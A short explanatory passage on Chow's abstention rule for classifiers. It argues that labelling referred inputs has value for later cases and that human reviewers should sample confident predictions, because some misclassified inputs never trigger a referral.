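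Chow's rule considers each input by itself, so it ignores a label's value for later inputs. If labelling one bat would save the system from referring ten later ones, at a loss of 0.2 each, the label is worth 2, ten times the loss from the referral that produced it. That justifies abstaining more often while a system is new. Reviewers should still check a random sample of confident answers, because the bats that the network represents most like birds will never trigger a referral.
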